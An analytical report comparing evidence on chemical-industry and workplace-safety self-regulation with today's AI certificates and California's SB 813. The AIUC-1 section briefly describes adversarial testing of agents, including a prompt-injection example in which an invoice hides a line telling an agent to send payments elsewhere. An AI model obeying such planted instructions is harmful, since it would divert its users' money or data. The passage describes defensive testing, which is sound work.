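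In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) warns of adverse selection, where companies with poor records join to look respectable, and of moral hazard, where members do less than they promised because nobody is checking. Optimists expected executives to shame laggards at the association's many meetings, and companies to learn from each other how to cut pollution more cheaply. Both views are plausible, but they predict different emissions.

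### Whether members cleaned up faster

For the years 1987 to 1996, King and Lenox examined 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Responsible Care had only 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

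Members tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, which makes sense because such companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. They also polluted more than similar companies outside the programme. Adverse selection probably doesn't explain this, because most of the early members already belonged to the association and acquired Responsible Care through that membership. King and Lenox also found no sign that especially dirty companies rushed to join after 1990.

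The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. But members improved no faster than non-members, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more, perhaps by drawing public attention to them.

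The evidence that members did worse than non-members is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When the researchers compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

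### Separating the programme from the companies that joined

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* raises two further problems with this result. King and Lenox had to estimate plant sizes in earlier years partly from production-change figures that companies reported inconsistently. For a plant whose output fell by 20%, a company might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. More importantly, nobody knew the direction of the selection effect. If companies joined because they found pollution hard to reduce and wanted help, the programme would have looked worse than it was.

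Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this by relying on the fact that a company joins as a whole, while each of its plants has its own emissions. Suppose local regulators are pressing Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow will have to do some of the work involved in Responsible Care anyway, so joining becomes cheaper. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons that have nothing to do with Louisiana. The researchers used this kind of outside influence so that they could estimate the effect of membership on a plant separately from that plant's own reasons for joining.

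The method assumes that a clean-up in New Jersey does not directly affect emissions in Louisiana. That is questionable, since Dow's engineers could use what they learned at one plant to improve another. The researchers' statistical tests found no problem, but they cannot prove the assumption. The method also doesn't work for companies with only one plant, so for those the researchers had to rely on factors such as whether the company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care began, which could reflect lasting differences between companies.

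Their final estimate, published in 2013, was that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The estimate covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel roughly four years of that decline.

The exact figure calls for some caution, because an earlier draft, which measured air pollution per employee at 2,735 plants, found no significant average effect. Its 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. In that draft, a simple comparison put members' pollution about 20% higher, but correcting for selection shrank the gap to between 3% and 5%, so most of the apparent harm came from which companies had joined. The programme may or may not have made pollution worse, but it is very unlikely to have reduced it much.

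### Fewer accidents, with less certainty about how many

The same two researchers found a better result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, and estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 of them a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%.

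In their presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, however, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report a higher raw accident rate at member plants (1.59 a year per 100 plants) than at other plants (1.12). They argue that members ran more dangerous plants and would have had far more accidents without the programme.

To correct for this, they used a rule that forced companies to cut certain hazardous air pollutants. Companies with a lot of these pollutants had to do much of the programme's pollution work anyway, so joining added little work, but the filters and incinerators they installed would not prevent an explosion. The approach is clever, but it implies that member plants would have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants if they had not joined, nearly four times the rate at non-member plants. That is hard to believe, and the estimate was only weakly significant.

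When the researchers instead matched member plants with similar non-member plants, they estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants, or roughly 30%. This estimate seems more realistic, although matching can't account for differences the data don't record. Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents in its early years, even though no outsider was checking.

### Outside certification from 2005

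By 2002 the programme was losing its purpose. Quality Digest reported in 2006 that only 25% of Responsible Care went beyond the law in 2002, down from 87% in 1988. Performance had levelled off in some areas, and outsiders were calling for independent oversight. The association had introduced voluntary peer reviews in 1996, but these did not check for legal violations or measure emissions.

The academic criticism also seems to have helped improve the programme. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited his research with Lenox with a direct role. When Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) covered that research, the association replied that it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system. The new system was a reason to expect better results in future, but it did not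 explain the poor results of the 1990s.

The new rules made certification mandatory for members from 2005. Accredited auditing firms visited each company's headquarters and some of its plants, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Members had to finish their audits by the end of 2007 and renew the certificate every three years. A company could also choose a version that combined Responsible Care with ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. Either way, it received an organisation certificate, which confirmed that it had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals but did not limit its emissions.

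In the finished study, which has the same title, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at plants outside the programme, to remove any industry-wide trend. Outside certification had no statistically discernible effect on average, a result that held across several versions of the analysis.

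*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used a similar method with 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect of certification on the probability or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so this study was more likely than the emissions study to miss a modest benefit.

Certification might have helped in ways these studies did not detect. The association announced the change in 2002, and some companies may have improved before the audits began. The 2013 draft also left out plants that moved into or out of the programme. If the prospect of an audit drove a careless company to leave the association, membership would have become a more reliable sign of quality, but the draft's comparison would have missed this. In some versions of the draft's analysis, members did better in 2009 and 2010,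 which could be a delayed benefit or could be due to the recession affecting members' output differently from that of non-members.

Still, anyone who thought that the lack of outside auditors was the programme's main problem should find these results disappointing.

### Workplace-safety certificates

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work, and the basis for its successor, ISO 45001. OHSAS 18001 required an organisation to have procedures for finding and correcting hazards, but it didn't set a maximum injury rate. Individual workplaces could obtain the certificate, whereas Responsible Care applied to a whole company through its trade association.

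Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined confidential certification records from 1995 to 2016, held by several of the world's largest certifiers, with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They examined separately which workplaces applied for certification and what changed afterwards.

There was a selection effect: workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. The researchers then matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed. In BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*, Toffel says they looked at several years before and after certification. BSI reports that about 300 workplaces were certified.

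Certification reduced the total number of injury and illness cases by an estimated 20%, and cases serious enough that the worker had to change jobs or take on restricted duties by 24%. A buyer can expect fewer injuries at a certified workplace both because safer workplaces applied and because they became safer after certification.

Certified workplaces might have left some injuries out of their records to protect their certificates. If so, minor injuries should have fallen the most, since they are the easiest to leave out. More serious cases fell more, which is some evidence against this, though managers also have a say in whether a worker goes on restricted duties. A new manager who cares about safety might also both apply for the certificate and make other improvements, and matching on past injuries would not detect this. BSI, which sells these certificates, overstates the evidence when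 it says the research "was able to conclusively prove" the benefit.

A Danish study, *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024), found a much smaller effect. It compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety management with 12,297 that did not, between 2010 and 2018.

| Time relative to certification | Risk of severe accidents compared with non-adopters | 95% confidence interval |
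|---|---|---|
| Two years before | 14% lower | 2% to 24% lower |
| Three years after | 15% lower | 3% to 25% lower |

Almost all of the difference existed before the workplaces were certified. It could be a pure selection effect, or the workplaces could have become safer while preparing for the assessment, in which case the prospect of certification would have prevented accidents. The Danish researchers could not tell which explanation was right. They also found no further reduction when they counted all reportable accidents instead of only severe ones.

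Selection can also favour less safe workplaces. The podcast *Organisational benefits of having a certified occupational health safety management system* mentions two Spanish studies in which organisations that sought certification tended to have worse accident records than those that did not. So a buyer can't assume that certified workplaces were safer before certification, even under a single standard.

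The American study is the best evidence in this group that certification itself can improve safety, because it had detailed data on individual workplaces and measured the outcome the standard was meant to change. But the Danish study was larger and found no improvement after certification, so a 20% reduction is probably too optimistic as a general prediction.

### Which explanations fit

The best available evidence does not support the most obvious explanation for the different results, which is outside checking. Early Responsible Care had no outside checks and did not reduce pollution, while OHSAS 18001 required an audit and seems to have reduced injuries in the United States. But Responsible Care later added outside audits, and its apparent success with accidents came before them. The association changed its management system at about the same time, so the studies cannot separate the effects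 of the two changes, but together they brought no measurable improvement in emissions or accidents.

A more promising explanation is that companies act on a programme when doing so also saves them money. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that accidents bring liability and insurance costs, and managers can prevent some of them at fairly low cost through closer attention. Responsible Care required chief executives to sign the annual reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings, which probably encouraged that attention. Cutting pollution often means buying new equipment, and if the emissions are legal, the company may get nothing back. This would explain why the same programme could reduce accidents but not pollution. It also fits the American injury results, since employers bear part of the cost of injuries.

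However, none of the studies measured these costs and compared companies where they were high with companies where they were low. The explanation also does not predict the Danish result, unless Danish workplaces had already made the cheap improvements.

Whether a standard requires processes or results can't explain the difference by itself, because both Responsible Care and OHSAS 18001 mostly required processes. A limit on emissions might have worked better than a promise of "ongoing reduction", but none of these studies included a scheme with such a limit.

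King and Lenox thought Responsible Care lacked punishment by well-informed outsiders. Their example of a program that had it was INPO, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed. Their explanation is reasonable, but Responsible Care's record can't be used to test it, because the association had still never expelled a member for breaking the codes when Vidovic and colleagues wrote their 2013 draft. The audits after 2005 gave the association better information about its members but didn't make expulsion a credible threat.

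To test whether penalties help, researchers would need a scheme that began enforcing them on a known date, and comparable data from companies inside and outside it. King and Lenox warned that their own study would have been almost impossible in many industries, because few have to report so much. A voluntary AI scheme would be hard to study for the same reason unless developers outside it also reported failures and injuries, ideally starting before the first certificate is issued.

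## AI certificates that companies can obtain today

Certifiers began issuing AI certificates before anyone had set up the failure reporting that would make the certificates' effect easy to study. In an early attempt in 2019, Malta's Digital Innovation Authority, a government agency, extended a voluntary certification programme designed mainly for blockchain technology to cover AI. The programme certified particular systems rather than companies. It seems to have had little influence, and there appears to be no reliable public count of the AI systems that passed.

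Three newer certificates matter more at the end of 2026. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, and the Joint Commission's certificate covers how a hospital uses it. AIUC-1 covers AI agents, which are programs that answer questions and also take actions, such as issuing a refund.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | Joint Commission certificate | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessors examine | The organisation's system for managing AI | How a healthcare organisation governs, checks and monitors the AI it uses | A particular agent and the controls around it |
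| Who assesses | An accredited certifier | The Joint Commission | The company behind the standard runs the technical tests, and an auditor it has accredited reviews the other evidence |
| Validity | Three years, with yearly surveillance | Not stated at launch | 12 months, with technical tests every quarter |
| Price | Individual quote | Not stated at launch | Individual quote |
| What the holder may claim | Its management system meets the standard | It has the safeguards and oversight to use AI responsibly | The named agent passed the tests and the audit |

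### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management of AI

Two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It requires an "AI management system", a set of policies, processes and controls. KPMG (2025) explains that such a system helps an organisation decide who is responsible for its AI, identify risks, manage the quality of its data and monitor its AI systems throughout their life cycle.

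The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same order as ISO 9001. A maker of recruitment software would first define which parts of its business the management system covers and whom its AI affects (clause 4). Its senior managers would adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities (clause 5). The company would then assess its risks, including the possible effects on applicants, and plan how to address them (clause 6). It would need competent staff and proper records (clause 7). It would then carry out its plans (clause 8), use internal audits to check whether they worked (clause 9) and correct what went wrong (clause 10).

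An annex adds 38 controls on matters such as data, suppliers and bias. A company can leave some out, but it must record which ones and why. AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001* points out that the standard leaves technical security controls to ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, so many companies get both certificates.

Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes an audit with two stages. In stage 1 the auditors review the documents and the design of the management system. In stage 2 they check whether it works in practice. If the recruitment company has a rule that it must compare results for men and women before every release, the stage 1 auditor would read the rule. The stage 2 auditor might pick a few releases, ask for the comparisons and find out what the engineers did when the gap was large. Certifiers quote a price for each client,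 and a big company with many AI systems needs more days of auditing than a small one.

Certifiers have had AI-specific rules only since July 2025, when ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006. It builds on the general rules for certifiers of management systems, which already forbid certifiers to act as consultants on the systems they certify and require someone other than the auditors to make the final decision. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements meant to ensure that certifiers are competent to assess companies that develop or use AI. These seem necessary, because an auditor experienced in information security might accept an impressive accuracy figure without asking whether the test examples had also been in the training data.

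Some well-known certificates are older than these rules. Sensiba, an American firm that audits AI management, reports that the US accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* (2026) dates the certificate of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to January 2025. It argues that certification became credible only later that year, once ISO/IEC 42006 was in place. That is a little harsh on the early certifiers, who could already get accreditation under the general rules. Still, buyers have good reason to ask which rules the latest surveillance audit for an early certificate followed.

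### How many companies hold ISO/IEC 42001

There seems to be no reliable count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), which reproduces the usual yearly count of certificates, covers 16 management standards but not ISO/IEC 42001. It lists about 1.47 million certificates for ISO 9001 and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001. The AI standard was only a year old then, so it must have had far fewer certificates than either.

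The available information is mostly press releases. According to AI CERTs, which sells AI training certificates and so benefits from interest in the subject, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Anthropic and dozens of smaller companies have announced certificates since late 2024. It also reports that cloud customers now ask new suppliers for proof of compliance and that several certifiers are fully booked. This looks like ordinary commercial demand, similar to the demand for ISO 9001, and it doesn't depend on government payments.

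The AI Governance Handbook also lists IBM's Granite, a family of AI models, among the holders. ISO/IEC 42001 only allows for the certification of a management system, so the certificate doesn't mean that the models passed a safety test, though a reader could easily conclude that it does. The general rules for certifiers prohibit holders from using a management system certificate in a way that suggests a product is certified, but a headline that names a product next to "ISO 42001 certified" gives much the same impression.

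### Why a certified company can still release an unsafe model

ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation set its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. Auditors check that the criteria are sensible and that the organisation applies them. If a company decides that its triage program can acceptably miss 2% of heart attacks, records the reason and monitors the rate, it could satisfy the standard, even though a hospital might consider 2% far too many. The auditors also work from samples of records and interviews, and do not try to make the model fail.

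A company may release several AI models between two yearly surveillance audits, and its certificate stays valid as long as its management system still works. The certificate covers only the activities that the company chose to include. A buyer who sees Anthropic's or Microsoft's certificate learns that the company assesses risks in an orderly way and that an outsider has looked at how it does so. This is useful, particularly when the supplier is unfamiliar, but the certificate does not show how often a given model makes dangerous mistakes.

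The European standards bodies decided that the AI Act needed a separate standard. CEN's *EN 18286* (2026) covers quality management for companies that provide AI, chiefly high-risk AI, and has an annex showing how it corresponds to ISO/IEC 42001. The two overlap a good deal, but the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 defines quality as compliance with all the requirements that the Act places on providers, while under ISO/IEC 42001 a company measures itself mainly against objectives that it has set. The draft also has sections on reporting serious incidents and monitoring products after sale. A company that holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will therefore have done only part of the work for the European standard.

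### The Joint Commission's certificate for hospitals

A safe AI product can still cause harm in a hospital that uses it badly. The Joint Commission (2025) notes in its guidance on AI that introducing even an FDA-authorised tool can disrupt a hospital's routines and lead to errors. A program that warns of sepsis, for example, is of little use if it sends so many false alarms that nurses stop reading them. The manufacturer can't fully test for this in advance because it depends on the ward.

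In June 2025, the Joint Commission began working with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit organisation founded by clinicians, to write practical guides and create a certification programme (Joint Commission, 2025). They released guidance on 17 September 2025 (Katten, *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*). The guidance is not binding. It covers governance, privacy, data security, the assessment of risk and bias, and the reporting of safety events, among other topics (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*).

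CHAI then turned the guidance into detailed "playbooks" with help from more than 100 healthcare organisations. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that they cover topics including a hospital's AI policy, its outside suppliers and how it manages a tool from selection to retirement. In June 2026, a few days after CHAI published the playbooks, the Joint Commission launched its certificate for the Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare.

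The requirements fall into five areas:

- governance
- data management
- the reduction of risk and bias
- monitoring and evaluation of whether the AI is safe and effective
- transparency, education and training

Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that applicants don't need the Commission's ordinary accreditation, and that the programme doesn't certify individual AI products.

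Reporting of safety events, a separate topic in the 2025 guidance, does not appear in any of the five headings. The Commission may treat it as part of monitoring. If so, it would be useful to know how strict the requirement is, because if a hospital learns that a tool is faulty and tells nobody, other hospitals using the same tool have to discover the fault themselves.

The Commission's leaders said they designed the certificate to suit both major health systems and small rural clinics (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*). This is reasonable because small clinics have the fewest AI specialists and probably need the most help, but it makes demanding, specific requirements difficult to set. Requiring every hospital to test each tool on its own patients' records before using it would be valuable at a large teaching hospital, but the same rule might be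 impossible for a clinic with one computer technician to follow.

Small hospitals will also find the work on bias harder once vendors of certified health records software no longer have to supply model cards for their predictive tools. A hospital seeking the Commission's AI certificate can still ask for that information, but the vendor may refuse.

### The first certified health system

Hackensack Meridian Health, the largest health network in New Jersey, became the first holder in July 2026. According to Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), the Commission looked at its oversight of AI, protection of patients' data, checks for risk and bias, monitoring, information for patients and staff training. Its chief medical informatics officer told Healthcare Dive that the network had been refining its AI systems for years. This is consistent with a selection effect, since the first hospital to apply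 is unlikely to be typical.

Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026) reports that, according to the network, every tool gets traced as in a hospital survey. For the sepsis program, such a trace might start with the committee that approved the purchase, go on to the results of local testing, and end with a nurse explaining what she does when an alert appears. That would be much more informative than a folder of policies. But the Commission's ordinary surveys also use tracing and have missed most of the serious deficiencies that state inspectors later found, so tracing alone doesn't guarantee that the Commission will notice a badly monitored tool.

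The network said the certificate recognised it as a national leader in "responsible, safe, and ethical adoption" of AI. The claim about safety goes further than the evidence, because the Commission assessed whether the network has good arrangements for checking its AI. Patients can't infer from this that a particular diagnostic program in the emergency department is accurate.

It isn't clear how many organisations have followed. 24x7 (2025) reported that the programme would be available to the more than 22,000 healthcare organisations that the Commission accredits or certifies. The certificate is only six months old and, unlike ordinary accreditation, brings no deemed status with Medicare. Many hospitals will probably want to know whether insurers, patients or courts give it any weight before they pay for it.

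### AIUC-1 and the testing of agents

AIUC-1 is the only one of the three certificates that involves attacking the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in July 2025. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) reports that AIUC raised $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, and consulted more than 100 security executives at large companies. Mindgard sells tools for testing AI, so it has an interest in the standard's success, but its account includes a good deal of criticism.

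The standard has more than 50 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. An applicant first finds out where its agent falls short. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's staff then help the applicant fill the gaps. AIUC also tests the agent, trying, for instance, to make it invent facts, leak data or use its tools unsafely. In a "prompt injection" attack, the testers hide instructions in material that the agent reads. An agent that handles invoices might receive one with a line telling it to send all future payments to a different account, which a well-protected agent would ignore.

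Finally, an outside auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms to the standard. Schellman, the first auditor AIUC accredited, says it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant. The British certifier BSI also offers the audit, as its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, and Sensiba has provisional accreditation. All three firms also audit companies for ISO/IEC 42001.

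AIUC draws on more than 5,000 test scenarios based on real incidents. Mindgard cautions that many of these are variations on the same attack, for example in different languages, and that the total matters less than whether the scenarios fit the agent. A voice agent that answers customers' calls can fail in very different ways from an agent that writes and runs code. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) reported that its aIQ Capture platform went through more than 900 tests for its certification.

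The certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC repeats the technical tests and revises the standard every quarter. In January 2026 it changed dozens of requirements and added a large set for voice agents. This schedule suits software much better than a three-year certificate with one visit a year. But a developer that updates its agent every week will make about 13 updates between tests, any of which could introduce a new weakness. AIUC has not published what happens when an agent fails a retest, including how long the developer has to fix it or whether customers find out. A buyer would need to ask for the latest quarterly results, as the security specialist Lenny Zeltser advises in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

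Zeltser says buyers should also check a certificate's scope and its auditor. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and which tools, data and model versions to include. A company could have its simplest agent certified and let customers assume that the rest are similar. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors who compete for repeat business have a reason to be quick and lenient.

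For high-risk AI, the most important gap is in the "society" area, which includes biased decisions and unequal effects on different groups. Mindgard lists security, safety and reliability as the areas in which the standard requires adversarial tests. Zeltser disagrees about safety, writing that documents alone can satisfy the requirements on both safety and society. If Zeltser is right, an AI recruitment agent could pass adversarial tests for leaking applicants' addresses, while the only evidence that it treats men and women equally is a written policy.

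Most of the certified agents that have attracted attention so far are for office work. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was the first company to hold the AIUC-1 certificate. Fieldguide (2026) announced that it was the first AI platform for audit and advisory work to get it, and KPMG announced that it was the first of the four biggest accounting firms to do so. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports BlackLine's announcement that it was the first certified "agentic financial operations platform". These announcements show that companies see marketing value in the certificate, but they don't show how many companies hold it or how many applicants failed.

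### The link to insurance

AIUC designed the certificate to go with an insurance policy. In Orrick's *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), AIUC's co-founder and chief executive, Rune Kvist, said that the certificate and the policy create confidence between companies that sell AI agents and their customers. He told Fortune (2025) that car insurers built crash-test standards and that the laboratories that test electrical appliances grew out of the insurance industry.

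ElevenLabs bought the first policy, which AIUC announced in February 2026. It covers financial losses from an AI agent's invented answers, data leaks and unauthorised advice, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). Kvist argues that a bank's head of risk has to approve or reject an agent on very little data, while a company that tests and insures many agents can compare them. The argument is sensible and should become stronger as AIUC sees more agents and claims.

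AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and earns money from the insurance. The security researcher Zack Korman has argued that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that wanted good ratings paid the agencies that gave them. AIUC also helps companies fill gaps, which adds to the problem because it then tests agents that its own staff have helped to prepare. The general rules behind ISO/IEC 42001 would not let a certifier do this kind of consulting for a client. Nuclear power also links inspection to insurance, but its insurer, NEIL, uses grades that a separate organisation awards.

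AIUC's founders reply that the insurance makes them more careful, because they lose money too if they certify a bad agent and it causes losses. Credit rating agencies had no such stake in the bonds they rated.

The reply is partly convincing, but AIUC's structure weakens it. Mindgard reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs the policies, sets the price and earns commission, while a partner such as the insurer Beazley pays the claims. Suppose, for illustration, that a policy costs $100,000 and AIUC keeps $20,000. If the agent causes a $1 million loss, the partner pays for it. AIUC still has a reason to be careful, because it may lose a bonus that depends on low claims, and the partner may end the arrangement if there are many such losses. But it risks much less than an insurer that pays claims with its own money.

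The same distinction matters for a broader argument for insurers. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that assessors have a conflict of interest when developers choose them, as in proposals for independent verification organisations like those in California's new law. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, which would put insurers' own capital behind their judgment of the risk. This argument supports a role for Beazley more than for AIUC.

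Insurance is also optional for certified companies. If a company doesn't buy a policy, AIUC risks only its reputation, since it has no claims to pay. Some harms would rarely lead to a claim under any policy. An applicant rejected by a biased AI recruitment agent will probably never find out why, so the agent could treat thousands of people unfairly while the insurer receives few claims.

### The accountants' offering of October 2026

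In October 2026 AIUC launched a joint certification with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body for American accountants, which has more experience of independent assessment. They describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a type of report in which an accountant examines a service company's controls over matters such as security and privacy (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). Many software buyers already ask for a SOC 2 report.

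AIUC-1 complements SOC 2, which doesn't cover risks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection. The partnership could also make AIUC-1 much more common, since companies could add it to a review they were going to have anyway. Accountants who write SOC 2 reports must be independent of the client under their profession's rules, which may improve the audit. But AIUC keeps the combination of roles that its critics object to unless someone else takes over the technical tests or the insurance. Zeltser also notes that auditors who promise a "fast and easy" SOC 2 report have damaged confidence in SOC 2, so involving accountants doesn't fully resolve concerns about the audit either.

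### Whether certified AI causes less harm

No published study appears to have compared the harm from certified AI with that from similar uncertified AI. The Joint Commission's programme is too new for such a study, and few agents have AIUC-1 certificates. ISO/IEC 42001 has existed for longer, but its certificates cover companies, and nobody publishes how many injuries or wrongful rejections each company's AI causes.

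Test results can't fill this gap on their own. An agent that resists 900 attacks is probably harder to attack than one that resists 500. If AIUC published how often agents fail on the first attempt and how much they improve by the next quarter, buyers would learn whether the process fixes weaknesses, but not whether those weaknesses would have hurt anyone.

AIUC and its insurance partners may end up with the most useful data, since they will see claims from real failures. If they also insured some agents without certificates, they could help show whether certified agents lead to fewer claims for the same amount of use. Fewer claims might not be due to certification, though, because careful developers may be more likely to seek it, as safer American workplaces were with OHSAS 18001. The nearest equivalent in healthcare would be to compare AI-related errors at hospitals with and without the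 Joint Commission's certificate, provided they all reported errors in the same way. The 2025 guidance encourages hospitals to report safety events, but reporting is voluntary, and a hospital that has just set up good monitoring would at first seem to have more errors than one without it.

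## Laws and accords on outside assessment of AI

In the United States, almost anyone can offer to assess AI systems without government approval. California passed two laws in September 2026 that will start to change this. Later that month, six companies signed an accord at the White House and promised to have outsiders audit their safety controls. The laws and the accord may affect who assesses AI and how much courts and customers rely on the results, though none of them creates a certificate.

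### SB 813 and its abandoned liability shield

In 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney rewrote his bill SB 813 to propose a certification scheme for AI. The bill had originally been about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the bill's versions and the legislature's analyses of them.

Under the 2025 scheme, the state's attorney general would approve private certifiers for three years at a time. Applicants would have to submit a plan for handling dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI models that act without human control. Approved certifiers would certify AI models and applications, and would have to withdraw the certificate from any that stopped meeting their requirements.

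In return, developers would get a safe harbour, which at first would have been close to complete immunity. If a certified product injured someone, the certificate would defeat the victim's lawsuit unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional. This would protect companies that used the product as well as its developer. A Senate committee's analysis gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold either the company or the developer liable.

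The analysis argued that immunity could make AI less safe. A developer with a certificate would have little financial reason to look for new dangers. A company using the product might avoid looking too, because knowing about a danger could make the harm seem intentional. Certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards, and the attorney general had few ways to stop them. The bill required the attorney general to approve at least one certifier, did not allow changes to the certifier's plan, and relied on the certifier to audit its own independence. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, thought only a handful of bodies would qualify and considered itself one of them.

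These are serious objections. If the certifiers missed as many problems as the Joint Commission's surveyors have, a certificate would be a poor reason to dismiss an injured patient's lawsuit. A group of academics and other AI experts supported the bill because they thought AI changes too quickly for government agencies to write good rules. That is a reasonable argument for using private assessors, but not for making their clients immune from lawsuits.

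McNerney then agreed to a weaker shield. A court would presume that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care unless the victim rebutted this with evidence. This would add little to the victim's task, because anyone who sues for negligence already has to prove that the defendant was careless. By mid-2026 this shield was gone too.

| Version of SB 813 | Who would approve assessors | What assessors would do | Effect in court |
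|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Attorney general | Certify AI models and applications | Certificate defeats most injury claims |
| 2025, after amendment | Attorney general | Certify specific models and applications | Court presumes reasonable care unless evidence shows otherwise |
| June 2026 | A state agency, using a new commission's criteria | Assess AI against a minimum or an advanced standard | No protection |
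| Enacted, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Assess the risks of AI by methods they propose themselves | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

### The standards that California did not write

The June 2026 version would have created a seven-member commission to write two kinds of voluntary standard, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A system that met the minimum standard would have satisfied the relevant state laws. One that met the advanced standard would have gone substantially further, with demonstrable results and a level of risk appropriate to its purpose and the people it affected. A maker of recruitment software, for example, could have used the minimum standard to show that its product complied with the law and the advanced standard to show that it was better than competing products.

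The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have enough expertise to set standards for healthcare, finance, transport and every other use of AI. It also complained that the bill did not specify whether the commission had to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedure, which lets the public comment on a draft. The committee took these points seriously and suggested more staff or specialist working groups. Legislative staff estimated that the commission and its standards would probably require tens of millions of dollars in ongoing spending.

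In August, lawmakers removed the commission and both kinds of standard but kept the working groups. Cost may have been one of their reasons. The change made the bill cheaper and less controversial, but it also removed the part that would have defined a good result for buyers. The enacted law governs who may call itself an approved assessor. Each assessor proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so two assessors could follow the law, examine the same triage program, and still disagree about whether it is safe enough.

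### What the enacted law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it became Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January.

The California law requires nothing of developers, and it states that no company has to hire an approved assessor or undergo an audit to develop, sell or use AI in the state. Its duties fall on the state's Government Operations Agency and on the assessors the agency approves, which the law calls independent verification organisations (IVOs).

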